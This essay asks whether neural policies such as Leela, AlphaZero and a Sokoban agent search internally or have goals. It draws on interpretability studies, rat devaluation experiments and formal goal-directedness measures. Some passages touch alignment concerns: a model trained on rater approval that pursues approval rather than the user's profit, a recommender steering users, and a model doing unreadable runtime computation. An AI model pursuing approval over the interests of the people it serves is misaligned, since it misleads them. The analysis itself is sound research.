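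| Layers used | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

Most of the strength appears in the last few layers. These ratings may underestimate the early layers, since Leela's output stage was trained to read only the final layer.

In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They selected hard puzzles much as Jenner's team had, and found 8,648 forgotten ones and 23,601 that Leela solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles led to checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

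The look-ahead still seemed to work. Patching gave a similar pattern, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. But later layers increasingly favored safe moves, and 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. Weakening Leela's sensitivity to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

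This caution probably helps in ordinary games, since the last layer, where most of the overriding happens, also adds about 600 rating points. But look-ahead is only one influence on Leela's choice, and a general bias toward safe moves can outweigh a forced win.

Explicit search recovers most of these wins. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two positions would have favored the correct move. With the search that Leela uses to generate its training games, the correct move got the most visits in 99.4 per cent of these puzzles.

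### The case for learned heuristics

These measurements could all be correct even if Leela does not search. Suppose that when a knight sacrifice opens the h-file next to the enemy king, a rook usually gives mate there. A network could learn this as a single pattern. It would then represent the rook's square and rely on that representation when choosing the knight move, without considering any alternatives. A network with enough such patterns could appear to look ahead in many positions.

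Some of Cruz's findings fit this explanation and suggest a collection of specialized mechanisms. The attention head that Jenner's team identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first move went to, and more when the line ends in checkmate. For some other kinds of puzzle, no single head had a strong effect. But the same head seems to respond to a given pattern whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five, so at least part of the machinery is reusable. Cruz says he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

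The choice of puzzles may also make look-ahead seem more common than it is. In 83 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original collection was 47 per cent. Their results were weaker for puzzles in which the two moves land on different squares.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports a related result for Maia, a chess network that also plays without search and has an adjustable skill setting. At higher settings, deeper layers matter most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. This shows that stronger play can depend on deeper layers, but the network could need them either to look ahead or to recognize more complicated patterns.

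The size of the network limits any search inside it. With 15 layers, Leela can take at most 15 steps in sequence. It can work on several lines at once, but not many. If each position has 30 legal moves, there are $30^3 = 27{,}000$ possible three-move lines. At any one layer Leela has $64 \times 768 = 49{,}152$ activations, fewer than two for each line. It therefore has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them individually, which is closer to the amortized policies in earlier sections than to a search.

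### Searches in unfamiliar forms

The reply to the sceptic is that nobody knows what a learned search has to look like. People usually picture a loop that grows a tree because that is how they write search programs. A network can instead do in successive layers what a program does in successive rounds of a loop, and can work on many parts of a problem in parallel. Guez and colleagues say that deep networks without recurrence should in principle support such repeated steps, although their non-recurrent networks solved slightly fewer levels than their recurrent ones. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

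The Sokoban research gives this reply some support. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for features of familiar kinds of search, such as a value for each plan, and did not find them. Yet the network did contain rival routes, represented by activations that spread across the board and suppressed each other. A similar failure to find search in a larger network would therefore be weak evidence that none is there.

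The Sokoban network's apparent limit on planning was not fixed. In 2024 the network, adapted for larger boards, solved long zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however much computation time it had. The later study got it to solve a level 40 squares wide by multiplying the strength of the connections that extend routes by 1.4. The procedure for building longer routes already worked, but the routes had apparently been too unstable to survive.

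However, the possibility that a network searches in an unfamiliar way isn't enough to defend premise 3. If every good answer counts as a sign of hidden search, the premise is no longer a claim about how systems work. Its defenders need to show that a particular network has candidates, that it evaluates them, and that the evaluation affects its answer.

### How much of direct competence it explains

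Researchers have come closest to showing this for the Sokoban agent. Erasing its stored routes cut its success by more than half, so learned search explains a large part of what it can do. However, the agent is a small network, with about 1.3 million parameters and a structure that matches the grid it plays on.

There is good evidence that Leela looks ahead and some evidence that it compares two lines, but only in selected positions. The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5 per cent of the original 900,000, but this percentage is not an estimate of how often Leela looks ahead. The researchers discarded most of the other puzzles because the weaker network could solve them, and that network may look ahead too. Nobody has measured how much weaker the policy network would be in ordinary games without its learned look-ahead. Explicit search still makes the same engine much stronger, so the learned look-ahead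 does not replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, most of which run on language models, optimize a goal internally. Learned search therefore supports premise 3 for one kind of Sokoban agent and perhaps for some chess positions. Nobody knows how much of the quality of other direct answers, including any that the shop owner might get, comes from search.

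## Whether a policy that does not search has goals

According to premise 4 of the original argument, a system that generates and evaluates candidate plans is a planner with an objective. The premise leaves open whether a system can have an objective without searching. Leela's policy network reliably picks moves that lead to wins, and winning may be its goal in a useful sense even when it doesn't look ahead.

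People who disagree about this are usually applying different criteria, so it helps to try each criterion on the same four cases:

- a chess tablebase that stores the best move for every position with seven pieces or fewer
- AlphaZero's policy network alone, playing the move it rates most probable
- a rat that experimenters have trained for so long that it presses a lever out of habit
- AlphaZero with its search

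Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system with an internal search and an explicit objective. AlphaZero with search meets this definition, but the tablebase doesn't. The policy network would meet it only if training had produced both the search and the objective inside the network.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

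The machine would reply as sensibly as a person, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and stored it. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument can be extended to goals. A stored reply that steers the conversation somewhere does so because a programmer chose it for that effect. The tablebase is the closest real thing to Block's machine, although it repeats moves that a program worked out, most of which no person had thought of.

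It's much less clear what to conclude about a trained network. Block allowed that a machine could have intelligence of its own if its designers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. AlphaZero's network chooses good moves in positions that no search ever examined, so it can't just be repeating stored answers. Any practical system has to generalize like this, because a table of every conversation or every chess position would be far too large to build.

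Block thought that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what this richness is. His argument, which relies on a machine that nobody could build, shows that intelligent behaviour isn't sufficient for intelligence. It is little help in judging networks, which do something between repeating stored answers and working them out.

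### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists have a more practical test, which the British psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in 1981:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also get another kind whether or not they press.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters make one kind of pellet repulsive by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this is the pellet they worked for, and for others it is the free one.
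3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces any food.

The experimenters withhold food in the last step so that the rats can't learn by trial that pressing now produces something unpleasant. A rat can work this out only by combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet makes it ill. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) recounts that rats pressed less when the experimenters had spoiled the food earned by pressing than when they had spoiled the free food. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it passes this test and a habit if it doesn't.

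Extended training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. An overtrained rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. This doesn't always happen. Rats trained for a long time on both a lever and a chain have come to press the lever out of habit, while their chain pulling still depended on the reward.

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the difference in terms of reinforcement learning. A *model-based* system values an action by predicting its outcomes $o$ and looking up what each is worth now:

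$$V(\text{press}) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{press})\,U(o).$$

A *model-free* system stores a single number for the action and moves it a little towards each reward $r$ that follows:

$$V(\text{press}) \leftarrow V(\text{press}) + \alpha\,\big(r - V(\text{press})\big).$$

Suppose a press produces a pellet 90 per cent of the time and a pellet is worth 1. After enough training, both systems assign a press a value of about 0.9. If the experimenters then make the pellet worth −1, the model-based value becomes −0.9 immediately. The stored value is still 0.9, because no press has yet had a bad result. During the test it falls only because the presses produce nothing. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it drops to about 0.31 after ten presses. Because this drop is the same whichever food the experimenters spoiled, they need to compare the two groups of rats.

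On this account, the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain. The model-based system makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early in training. After long training, the stored values become reliable while looking ahead still introduces errors, so behavior becomes habitual. The stored value is much like an amortized answer, since the rat computed it over many earlier presses and now only has to recall it.

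Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose instead that an animal joins several actions into a sequence and chooses the sequence as a whole. The animal doesn't evaluate each action separately, so a rat's lever presses can look insensitive to the value of the food even if its decision to start the sequence was goal-directed. If this account is right, a single insensitive press is weak evidence that the rat has no goal.

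AlphaZero's designers could run the same test by scoring a loss as +1 and a win as −1. From the next move on, the search would look for ways to lose, although the policy network's old priors would still direct its first simulations towards moves that used to be good. Without search, the network would keep choosing those moves until someone retrained it, so by this test its play is a habit, like the overtrained rat's pressing.

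Whether a tablebase program counts as having a goal depends on what the table stores. A table of moves would give the same moves if the scoring changed. But the Syzygy tables store results, and the program chooses its move by comparing the results after each legal one. Reversing this comparison would immediately make it choose moves that lead to lost positions. Two programs could therefore have made the same moves in every game so far, even though only one counts as having a goal.

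### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett cared less about how a system works than about how best to predict it. We can predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the *intentional stance*, or from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, which he called the *physical stance*. We don't need to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because Newton's laws predict its path better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" and "it switches the heater on below 20 degrees" are about equally simple and accurate.

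Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under a weighted mixture of possible devices, $M_d$, and under a mixture of possible agents, $M_g$. If the two are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

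$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One experiment used an object that moves around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. A device reacts only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, for example by following the walls.

Suppose the object takes ten steps over empty floor, straight towards the red balloon. The device mixture contains no prior information about which of the four moves goes with empty floor ahead, so it assigns these ten steps a probability of 1 in 286. The agent mixture covers only four possible goals and an unknown rate of mistakes, so it assigns them a probability of about 1 in 44. The probability that the object is an agent is then about 87 per cent. That probability would fall if the object walked straight past the balloon.

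Orseau and colleagues apply the same reasoning informally to AlphaGo's policy network when it plays without search. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words. They conclude that an entirely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance. The same would apply to AlphaZero's network.

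A short program can generate the whole 18-terabyte tablebase from the rules of chess, and that program also counts as a description of a device, so the tablebase's size doesn't make it an even clearer case. Orseau and colleagues note that if shorter programs always get more weight, an agent description can have only a limited advantage. One of their remedies is to count running time as well, which would penalize a program that has to generate the whole table before making a move.

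Throughout training, "the rat presses whenever it sees the lever" and "the rat wants the pellets" predict the same behavior. Their predictions differ only after the experimenters spoil the food. The overtrained rat then keeps pressing, so the reflex description predicts better. Watching a policy in ordinary use may therefore not show which description will still be accurate when something changes.

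### A measure with degrees

A probability of 87 per cent expresses how sure the observer is, not how goal-directed the object is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines degrees of goal-directedness by how much better one can predict a policy's choices if one assumes that it pursues a particular utility function than if one guesses at random.

The prediction has to allow for incompetence, because a system can pursue a goal badly. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of skill. They call the measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), and for a policy $\pi$ and utility function $U$ it is

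$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{m}} \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^{\text{m}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

$\Pi_U$ is the set of these most random policies, one for each level of skill. The sum runs over the decisions $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for each decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_U$ have the form

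$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]\big),$$

where $\beta = 0$ means choosing at random and a large positive $\beta$ means nearly always choosing the best option.

Their example is a mouse that can see cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction comes from $\beta = \ln 2$, which also gives an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese. Its average log probability is

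$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50,$$

compared with $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the most that is possible for one choice between two options.

The same calculation works for chess. In an invented example, a position has 30 legal moves and only one of them wins. A tablebase, which is a lookup table, always plays the winning move. AlphaZero plays it 99 per cent of the time with search and 90 per cent of the time with the policy network alone. When either version misses it, it picks one of the other 29 moves at random. With a utility function that counts only winning, the tablebase scores 3.40 nats, AlphaZero with search 3.31, and the network alone 2.74. The tablebase is therefore the most goal-directed by this measure, although a definition based on search would not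 count it as goal-directed at all.

The score also depends on how easy the goal is. If 15 of the 30 moves win, a player that always picks a winning move scores only 0.69, because a random player would win half the time. MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal and avoid a cliff. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats when only one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did. When they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed above 30, because the policy consistently headed for the nearest goal squares, which is a narrower goal than the official one.

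More strangely, the measure gives the worst possible policy for a task the same score as the best possible one, so an adviser that reliably ruined shops would score as just as goal-directed towards profit as one that saved them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits their aim of measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's results are accidental, and that one could make the scores negative for policies that do worse than random.

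The measure also doesn't reliably separate ends from means. If an adviser affects a shop's profits only through the shop's prices, the adviser must score at least as high for controlling prices as for controlling profits. The user also has to choose which variables to measure. Every policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model only against the text it writes, and one would have to look at what happens to the shop.

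### Whether the policy would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example against Orseau and colleagues' test, which is based only on what a system actually does.

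They use a mouse too, but put it on ice. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

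Kenton and colleagues use such changes to separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that reaching a particular square was only a means to getting the cheese. MEG can't always make this distinction because it is computed only from the policy's behavior in the existing environment.

#### Whether retraining counts

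Whether a trained policy counts as an agent depends on what one includes in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training and generally can't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

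AlphaZero's training process is therefore an agent, but its policy network by itself is not. Likewise, the program that generates the tablebase is an agent and the tablebase is not, since running the program with different rules would produce a different table. AlphaZero with search can partly adapt without retraining. If its designers changed the rules used in the search to make stalemate a win, the search would look for stalemates within its tree, but the value network would still evaluate more distant positions by the old rules.

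The overtrained rat fails the devaluation test, but it would stop pressing the lever after enough bad pellets because, unlike a frozen network, it keeps learning. Whether it counts as having a goal therefore depends on the period considered, since its pressing doesn't adapt over ten minutes but does over several days.

Commercial language models are in a similar position if their developers regularly update them. The version the shop owner uses today has fixed parameters, but the company may train the next version on customers' ratings of this one's advice. Someone predicting what the model's advice will be like in two years has to consider this training, though it doesn't affect the current version's next answer.

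The training process may also have a different goal from the one users assume. Suppose customers became much more sensitive to prices, so that a price rise would ruin most shops, but the people rating the advice hadn't noticed. Training on their ratings would produce the same advice as before. If the raters instead came to dislike price rises, the advice would change even if nothing had changed for the shops. The model and its training together would then be an agent that pursues approval, and it would pursue profit only as far as raters approved of it. Kenton and colleagues reach a related conclusion about a recommender system whose designers reward it for predicted clicks. If the predictions come from past user data, the system may still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

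A frozen network can also adapt if someone can describe the change to it. If the owner tells a language model that her customers are unusually loyal, it might recommend a larger price rise, even though its parameters stay the same. Being frozen limits AlphaZero's policy network more, because it takes only positions as input and nobody can describe such a change to it.

MacDermott and colleagues criticize this definition because it gives only a yes-or-no answer and relies on an undefined distinction between ordinary variables and the "mechanisms" that govern them. One can describe the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that looking at how behaviour responds to changes might distinguish true goals from goals that only fit the behaviour in usual situations. This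 is a large advantage when a policy will face unusual situations.

### Policies that contain a model of the world

A policy that pursues many different goals must at least contain a lot of information about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an estimate of the probability $p$ of every possible next state, given the current state and action. You can use these probabilities to simulate the whole environment.

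The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities don't change over time, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that the goal is part of its input. It always acts the same way given the same goal and history.
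- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can query such a policy can then work out estimates $\hat p$ that satisfy

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent gets within 10 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. These models may still be inaccurate about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability, and an imperfect agent may never have had to learn about them.

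The proof gives the policy a choice between two outcomes. Suppose the shop owner can hand out leaflets in the morning, and there is a fixed but unknown chance that this brings in a new customer that day. The policy's goal is to hand out leaflets on 100 mornings and get a new customer either on at most $r$ of those days or on more than $r$. An ideal policy pursues the more likely outcome, and its actions show which one it has chosen. If it changes its choice when $r$ reaches 30, the chance of a new customer must be about 30 per cent. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model from the policy's choices alone.

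Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to less general agents.

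The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect play by such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which can be the same action whether it works 30 or 90 per cent of the time. The theorem also gives no guarantee about AlphaZero's policy network or the tablebase, because each pursues only one goal.

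#### Why a model is not yet a search

This theorem shows that an agent that can plan for many goals must contain a model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, so the theorem doesn't prove premise 3.

A version of Block's machine for some small environment could be a lookup table that stores an action for every combination of goal and history. If the stored actions are good enough, the table satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem, and the procedure will recover an accurate model of the environment from it. Yet the table only looks up entries at runtime. The information about the environment got into the table when someone worked out the entries, and extracting it as a model takes a separate program that runs many carefully chosen queries.

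A system can also use a model without searching. Karnofsky's two-line program uses a model to predict the result of an action the user names, but it never compares one action with another. The experiments on the Sokoban agent tested for such comparisons inside the network. The theorem uses only the policy's outward behaviour, so it can't replace those experiments.

A policy that can reliably guide shop owners to many different long-term goals without search can't consist of a few simple rules of thumb. It must contain the information needed to predict what happens to shops, even if nothing in the network ever makes such a prediction.

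### Verdicts on the four cases

The criteria conflict most over the tablebase and the policy network, but much of the conflict disappears once one specifies what one wants to predict. The shop owner mainly needs to know whether an adviser will keep giving good advice in ordinary conditions, and a behavioural measure is enough for that. If her circumstances or aims might suddenly change, devaluation and adaptation matter more. In the table, the chess programs' MEG is measured with respect to winning, and the rat's with respect to getting pellets.

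| Criterion | Tablebase of moves | Policy network alone | Overtrained rat | AlphaZero with search | Useful for predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search with an explicit objective | No | Only if training produced both | No, if the habit is model-free | Yes | Whether more runtime computation is likely to help |
| Block's argument, extended to goals | No | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Whether it can handle cases that nobody prepared |
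| Devaluation | No | No | No | Yes | What it does just after the goal loses its value |
| Orseau and colleagues | Yes, if running time counts | Yes | Not after the food is spoiled | Yes | The next action of a system too complicated to describe mechanically |
| MEG | Highest of the chess programs | Lower | High during training | High | How reliably it gets a result in familiar situations |
| Kenton and colleagues, no retraining | No | No | No | Partly | How it responds to a sudden change |
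| Kenton and colleagues, with retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | What later versions or further learning will lead to |

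## Where the search happens instead

Whether a trained policy counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the training that produced it. Premise 3, that finding a rare good plan requires generating candidate plans and evaluating their consequences, is similarly ambiguous because it leaves open who has to search, and when.

### Two readings of premise 3

On the *origin reading*, a good plan must come from a search at some point, perhaps years before anyone asks for it. On the *runtime reading*, the system that answers must search after the question arrives. As far as anyone can tell, the retired retailer who recognizes the shop owner's trouble at a glance doesn't search when asked, so he is a counterexample to the runtime reading. He fits the origin reading well, because he watched several hundred owners try things and remembered what worked.

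The usual defence of premise 3 is that something has to tell the good plans from the bad ones. This supports only the origin reading, since the sorting could have happened at any time. The same goes for Wentworth's remark that the hard part is choosing the plan. Yudkowsky's example of the cat even depends on the origin reading, because the search he describes happened during evolution and in earlier pounces.

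According to premise 4, a system that generates and evaluates candidates is a planner, and the conclusion is that the adviser contains one. Both depend on the runtime reading, as does Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. The argument therefore supports the other reading but relies on the runtime one. This is easy to miss with Karnofsky's loop, because all of its searching happens when the user asks.

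The origin reading is easier to defend, but it isn't obviously true. For example, the rent cut that would save the shop is its monthly loss divided by its rent, so nobody has to try out different cuts. Similarly, the guided missile in Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* tracks its target with a simple model of the world but probably steers by explicit formulas instead of a search.

A defender could reply, probably correctly, that people discovered arithmetic and missile guidance by trial and error. But this premise is broad enough to apply to any adviser, so it is informative only if one can say where the search took place, what it optimized and which cases it covered.

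| Where the search happens | What it optimizes | Cases it covers | What the answering system inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engine that labels data | The engine's estimate of the result | Positions in the dataset | The engine's judgements, with their errors |
| Tree search in self-play | Estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the prior | Positions that self-play reaches | Improved move probabilities |
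| Gradient descent | Average loss or reward | The training distribution | Parameters that do well on average |
| People whose thinking is in the text | Whatever each person wanted | Problems that people wrote about | Plans, methods and mistakes |
| A user who tries the advice | Results in the user's own case | One case | Nothing, unless the results reach the system |

### The engine behind ChessBench

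ChessBench is the clearest example, because one can work out how much search went into it. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the dataset's labelled moves:

$$15{,}316{,}914{,}724 \times 0.05 \text{ s} \approx 766 \text{ million s} \approx 8{,}864 \text{ days}.$$

DeepMind's largest network needs none of this time when it plays. Ruoss and colleagues found that the network took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with 1,525 for Stockfish when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. At a saving of about 1.47 seconds per move, the total time saved equals the labelling time after roughly 520 million moves, which is close to the number of positions in the dataset. This estimate is rough because the two programs run on different hardware and it leaves out the computation used to train the network on 128 specialized chips.

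The labels also depend on earlier work. Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small network trained on data from an earlier version of Stockfish, which used human rules of thumb. The labelled positions come from games between people, who presumably thought about their moves. DeepMind's network therefore depends on at least two generations of engine search and on a good deal of human judgement about which positions are worth reaching.

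Using more search to produce the training labels doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In a test with a smaller network and dataset, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move to produce the labels, and the network's puzzle accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.0 to 83.3 per cent. Label quality was evidently not what limited the network's accuracy at that scale.

The choice of positions mattered much more. The researchers had removed duplicate positions from the dataset. When they instead sampled positions in proportion to how often they occur in real games, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 per cent, probably because the network saw less variety. The search behind each label was the same in both versions.

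The network can also learn the engine's mistakes. Stockfish kept its stored results as it went through the moves in a position, so its estimates were less accurate for the moves it examined first. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data.

### Tree search as a step of training

AlphaZero has no stronger engine to copy, so it makes its own training targets by searching. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a study of AlphaZero agents playing Connect Four and Pentago, measures the cost of training as

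$$C = S \cdot T \cdot F \cdot D,$$

where $S$ is the number of updates to the network, $T$ the simulations per move, $F$ the cost of one pass through the network and $D$ the new positions that self-play generates for each update. The formula omits the cost of the updates themselves, because it is so much smaller. Nearly all of the training cost is search.

It is less obvious what this search optimizes, since AlphaZero's designers wrote the rule for choosing which move to explore by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the resulting visit counts approximate the solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning. The problem is to find the move probabilities $y$ that maximize

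$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}, \qquad \lambda = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the search's estimate of the value of move $a$, $P(a)$ is the network's prior, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of possible moves. The first sum rewards putting probability on good moves. The second is a penalty that grows when $y$ gives very little probability to a move with a high prior. As $N$ grows, $\lambda$ shrinks and the estimated values count for more.

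As an invented example, suppose there are only two moves and $c = 1$. Move A has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0, and move B has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.2. If these values stay fixed, the best $y$ gives B a probability of 28 per cent after 16 simulations and 89 per cent after 1,600.

Grill and colleagues proved that AlphaZero always explores the move whose extra visit would raise this objective fastest. If the best solution stays fixed during the search, each move's share of visits ends up within $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ of its share in that solution. With 30 moves, this bound is under 2 percentage points after 1,600 simulations, but after 5 simulations it is 83 points, too loose to guarantee much.

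They then replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the new version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, mostly because the network had a better target to learn from. The two versions performed similarly at about 24 simulations. The experiments covered only Atari games and simulated robots, but MuZero uses the same search as AlphaZero, so they expected similar gains in AlphaZero.

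The connection to MPO, a reinforcement learning method without tree search, matters more here than the practical gain. MPO also finds improved action probabilities by solving a problem of this kind, then trains the network to reproduce them. The main difference is that MPO gets its values from a learned estimate, while AlphaZero gets them from a tree search. So in AlphaZero, the search has almost literally moved into training, because each search improves the policy for one position and training adds that improvement to the network.

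The network keeps the changed probabilities but not the tree. When it plays without search in a new position, its move reflects what earlier searches found in similar positions, and there is no lookahead from the new position unless the network has learned to do it internally.

How well this works for a position also depends on how often self-play reaches positions like it. *Scaling Laws and Zipf's Law in AlphaZero* reports that a few positions come up very often in AlphaZero's games while most are rare, and that the program learns the frequent ones first. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* traces this uneven frequency to the shape of the game tree. Every game includes the starting position, but very few reach any particular position thirty moves later.

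### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021) measured how far extra training can replace search at runtime in AlphaZero-type programs for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the runtime computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the search looked only at the current position.

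Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many games the program will play, because training happens once and search happens in every game. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program uses a million units of computation for training and 15 units per game. Increasing training to ten million units reduces the computation per game to one unit. The extra training saves computation overall only after about 643,000 games. It therefore makes sense for a popular Hex website, but someone who wants to play a single strong game should use search instead.

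Jones's result supports the origin reading and counts against the runtime reading, at least in Hex. The program can give up its search at runtime and keep its strength, but only because it searched far more beforehand. Jones also found that the strength a program can reach with a fixed amount of computation falls predictably as the board gets larger. A rate measured in 2021 on small Hex boards may not hold for chess, let alone for advice to shops.

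Later results are harder to turn into an exchange rate between training and search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* gives an exponent of roughly 1.3 for Jones's data, which would mean that ten times as much training computation multiplies a program's odds of winning by about 20. But the study concerns training and doesn't measure how much runtime search would have the same effect.

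GPT-6 Astra does nearly as well on Greenblatt's problems with only filler text as Claude Opus 4.5 does with reasoning, which suggests a similar exchange between training and runtime computation in language models. Calculating the exchange rate would require knowing how much computation went into training each model and how much unreadable computation Astra does at runtime.

### Gradient descent, human text and the user

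For every neural network, some of the search happens in gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss. *Selection vs Control* calls this kind of process *selection*: it constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality and tries again, and only the final output matters. Here each candidate is a whole policy rather than a plan for this shop. Each training step finds a small change to the parameters that would improve the answers to a batch of examples, and training repeats this until the answers are good on average.

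A policy selected for its average performance can do badly on rare cases. If one shop in a thousand has a landlord who is also its supplier, a policy can give all of those shops terrible advice and its average performance will drop very little. A planner working on one of these shops would at least evaluate options for that shop's situation.

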